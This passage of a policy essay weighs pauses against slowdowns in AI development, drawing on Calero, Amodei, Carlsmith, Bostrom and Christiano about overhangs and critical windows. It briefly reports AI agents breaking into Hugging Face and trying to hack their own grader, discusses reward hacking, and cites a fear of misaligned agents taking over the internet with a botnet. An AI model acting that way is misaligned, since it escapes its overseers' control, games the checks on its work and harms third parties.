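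The comparison also assumes that developers would gain all ten points at the end, and that lessons from studying weaker models still hold for dangerous ones. If those lessons don't hold, people lose little research by passing through the weaker models quickly. The essay accepts the second assumption for the sake of argument, but says the case against pausing still fails because of how fast developers would have to use up the overhang.

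Researchers who think they will learn most from the strongest models often expect to do most of their useful work in the last few years before superintelligence, at best. A surge takes that time away only if it is much shorter than those years would have been, so developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. According to the essay, they probably could not, because a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting infrastructure, fewer people would enter the field, and many of the remaining steps have to happen in sequence.

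One reply is that this describes a much broader pause than governments are likely to adopt. If a rule stops only the largest training runs, most inputs keep growing. In the earlier calculations, a three-year pause of that kind led to a net delay of well under a year.

If catch-up is nearly complete, the first-order effect almost disappears, leaving mostly the side effect. In the simple model, a pause of length T gives people T more time with the models they had when it began and cT less time with the stronger models that follow. The pause therefore makes things worse if late time is worth more than 1/c times as much as early time. That means more than twice as much when c is 0.5, but only slightly more when c is 1. The essay's presumption in favour of the first-order effect is reasonable for a restraint that slows most inputs, but not for a narrow cap on training.

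The 2023 essay also predates AI's current role in research. Developers with thousands of automated researchers could probably use up an overhang faster than its author expected. But automated researchers would also speed up the final stretch if there were no pause. The AI Futures Project's example of an unrestrained takeoff lasts only a year and a half, so steady progress may not provide the slow final years that critics of a pause want to protect.

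### Moving slowly through a critical window

The table suggests that the timing of a restraint matters more than its length. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes this the main argument against a short, early pause. A *critical window* is the range of AI capability just before serious danger, where preparation helps most. For unemployment, it might come when AI has begun to displace workers and politicians have the strongest reason to act. For misaligned AI, it might come when models are similar enough to dangerous ones for realistic experiments and can do much of the safety research themselves.

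A six-month pause well before the window adds no time inside it and delays the evidence people would use to locate the window. If the surge afterwards overlaps with the window, people have less time in it than they would without the pause. Calero expects the loss of time to be greater when the pause is longer or stricter, or ends closer to the window.

Calero would instead slow AI down before it reaches the window and keep it slow until people have done what they need to do there. Suppose that inputs again grow at half their normal rate for two years, but a rule lets the frontier advance at half speed instead of stopping it. The frontier keeps up with the inputs, so no unused inputs accumulate, and developers still end up one year behind. A stretch of progress that would have begun after three months and lasted 12 now lasts 21 months, compared with four after the pause. But it begins six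 months from now, whereas with the pause it would have begun more than two years from now.

Whether a pause or slow progress is better depends on what people need to prepare. If they need nearly dangerous models, slow progress is much better. If they need to secure data centres or set up a regulator, they can do that during a pause and may prefer to finish before the dangerous models exist. Calero accepts that a pause could be right if harm comes suddenly at some level of capability, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation isn't much more effective near the danger. It could also be right if preparation takes so long that even slow progress would leave too little time.

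Staying in the window longer can also do harm. Thieves have more time to steal the models, more developers learn to build them, and somebody may misuse them. Calero therefore thinks staying there without doing useful work could be worse than moving on. People may also run out of useful things to learn from models at one level of capability, in which case the regulator should let AI improve a little and then slow it down again.

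A slowdown can still create an overhang if inputs grow faster than the rule allows the frontier to advance. More companies and countries can then afford to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. Calero expects the pressure to break the limit to weaken in a slowdown of five years or so, because lower demand for chips would by then have slowed their improvement too.

A constant limit on research compute adds most of the extra time early, a drawback the AI Futures Project found. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose AI would take 24 months to get through an early stage and, because it speeds up its own development, only six to get through a later, more dangerous one. A limit that triples the length of both stages adds 48 months to the first and only 12 to the second.

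The cap could still be worth having, because 12 more months in the dangerous stage is a lot. But a government that wanted most of the added time to come late would have to tighten the cap as AI improved, or use a rule that slows fast progress more than slow progress, such as a waiting period. Calero wants limits that regulators can adjust, with a tax on research compute below a hard cap and a separate limit on single training runs. It is hard to know when to tighten such limits. The AI Futures Project still sees some value in starting early, because regulators would get practice and a first set of limits would make later ones easier to adopt.

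### What people would do with extra time

Amodei thinks slowing AI earlier would have achieved very little. In his September essay, he writes that the question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" In 2023, he argues, AI models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

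Researchers can now study the failures of misaligned AI directly, whereas in 2023 they mostly had to imagine them. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

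Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. This claim is about slowing down rather than pausing, since in November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's view of 2023 suits his company, which became a leader in the years it would have spent partly paused. His view also covers only part of what people could have done with the time, since security engineers, regulators and legislators didn't need deceptive models to start work. If half the delay from a six-month pause in 2023 had lasted, today's AI would be about three months less advanced, which is significant if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months. Still, the 2023 letter asked for the time mainly so that researchers could make AI safer, and Amodei's argument is strong on that point.

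Others doubt that a year or two is enough even now. Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, developers would still not know how to make superintelligence safe when a short pause ended, and that would matter more than the surge that followed.

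Carlsmith asks how much each year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements.

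Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses similar reasoning but counts only people alive today. As Carlsmith summarises it, even a 99% initial risk of death from superintelligence justifies a long delay only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Bostrom's calculation therefore supports a slowdown of a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith would allow a longer slowdown because he also counts future generations and thinks Bostrom overestimates how many people die each year.

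By these figures, the size of the surge and what researchers do before it matter more than the lost year of benefits. Suppose the research done during a two-year pause lowers the risk from AI by three percentage points, but the surge afterwards raises it by five. The pause then does net harm of two points, and losing a year of benefits adds less than one. If the surge raises the risk by only one point, the pause is clearly worthwhile.

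How much alignment researchers can do during a pause depends partly on whether the rules let them use AI. Carlsmith considers human researchers too few and too slow, so he wants a restraint that lets AI systems do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, but Carlsmith expects most biological methods to take more than a decade. On that timeline, a short pause would end before these more intelligent researchers existed, and a surge would then begin with alignment still unsolved.

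Carlsmith lists overhangs among the possible harms of restraint but worries more that international restraint would concentrate power or help authoritarian countries. He also thinks it is a mistake to picture a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. Such rules would also limit a surge if governments kept enforcing them.

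### Speeding up now to slow down later

If developers later make up part of a delay, a speed-up should also make their later progress slower. Altman's preference for starting early relied on this. Christiano, who supported threshold policies and considered a narrow pause risky, estimated the size of this effect in July 2023. His estimate appeared in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), which defended publishing research on the capabilities of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps.

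Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they invested only millions in agents, easy improvements to agents would pile up until somebody spent more. Working on agents now would use up some of those improvements and slow progress later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought that a day when AI was very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023.

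With these numbers, the trade breaks even, because people lose one early day and gain half a late day, which is worth the same. The speed-up is the two-year pause in reverse, since developers won back half of the pause too. At the top of Christiano's range, the speed-up is a net gain of almost a day, and at the bottom it is a net loss of a full day.

Christiano said it was unclear whether the net effect was positive or negative, and he strongly discouraged people from accelerating AI as a way to make it safer. His argument didn't cover every kind of speed-up. If someone speeds up everything by a day, AI arrives a day earlier and progress doesn't slow later to make up for it. Christiano thought that speeding up neglected areas would lead to slower progress later, but that better or more plentiful chips would speed up later progress substantially. On that view, having fewer chips now would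 delay AI by more than the original slowdown.

To illustrate, he imagined GPT-4 being trained in 2012 for $250 million, on more, but worse, computers. He thought this would have made the world safer because AI would already have been using much more of the world's computing power. Developers would have found it hard to scale up further, and an intelligence explosion might have been several times slower. But he expected further acceleration in 2023 to be harmful, because by then society was doing much more to understand AI and developers could still scale up a great deal.

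Earlier that year, Christiano had made a similar argument about his own work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He thought that if safety researchers had avoided the method because it made AI more useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly, which would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to one where it cost $1 billion, because the higher cost would leave less room to scale up suddenly. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

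One critic replied that the method was behind the success of ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft and did as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that even without ChatGPT, people were bound to notice what language models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out. If so, ChatGPT brought the race forward by only a few months. Neither could show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

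His claim that extra time is worth more later has held up well. Researchers now have real failures to study, and Amodei, who once saw little use for extra time, has asked for a year or two. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI.

There is less sign of a later slowdown that offsets the early gains. Christiano expected early investment to make later scaling harder, as companies used up the available chips and had to wait for new factories. Memory and advanced chips are scarce, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, and progress on METR's software tasks has sped up. Christiano rejected the opposite view, that early investment leads to more investment later. So far, events fit that view at least as well as his, although the slowdown could still come when companies run out of money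 or chips to buy.

AI's help with research also works against a give-back. Anything that puts better AI into research two weeks sooner could bring later milestones forward by more than two weeks, just as a waiting period can delay them by more than its own length. Christiano expected AI to do much of the thinking in later years, but he thought the effects cancelled out because time in those years would be both more valuable and harder to win back.

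Christiano's forecast about the safety of agents has done worst. He welcomed progress on agents partly because he thought they would be an unusually safe kind of AI. He expected them to work through steps that people could understand, and thought they might become as useful as people before any serious *reward hacking*, where an AI gets a high score by cheating. A reader replied under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that developers would probably train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, without such clear steps. The agents' attack on their own grader in July is hard to reconcile with Christiano's forecast.

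Without that safety benefit, the case for speeding up depends on how much late time is gained for each early day lost, and on how much more a late day is worth than an early one. If each early day lost gains only a fifth of a late day, rather than half, a late day has to be worth five early ones for the trade to break even.
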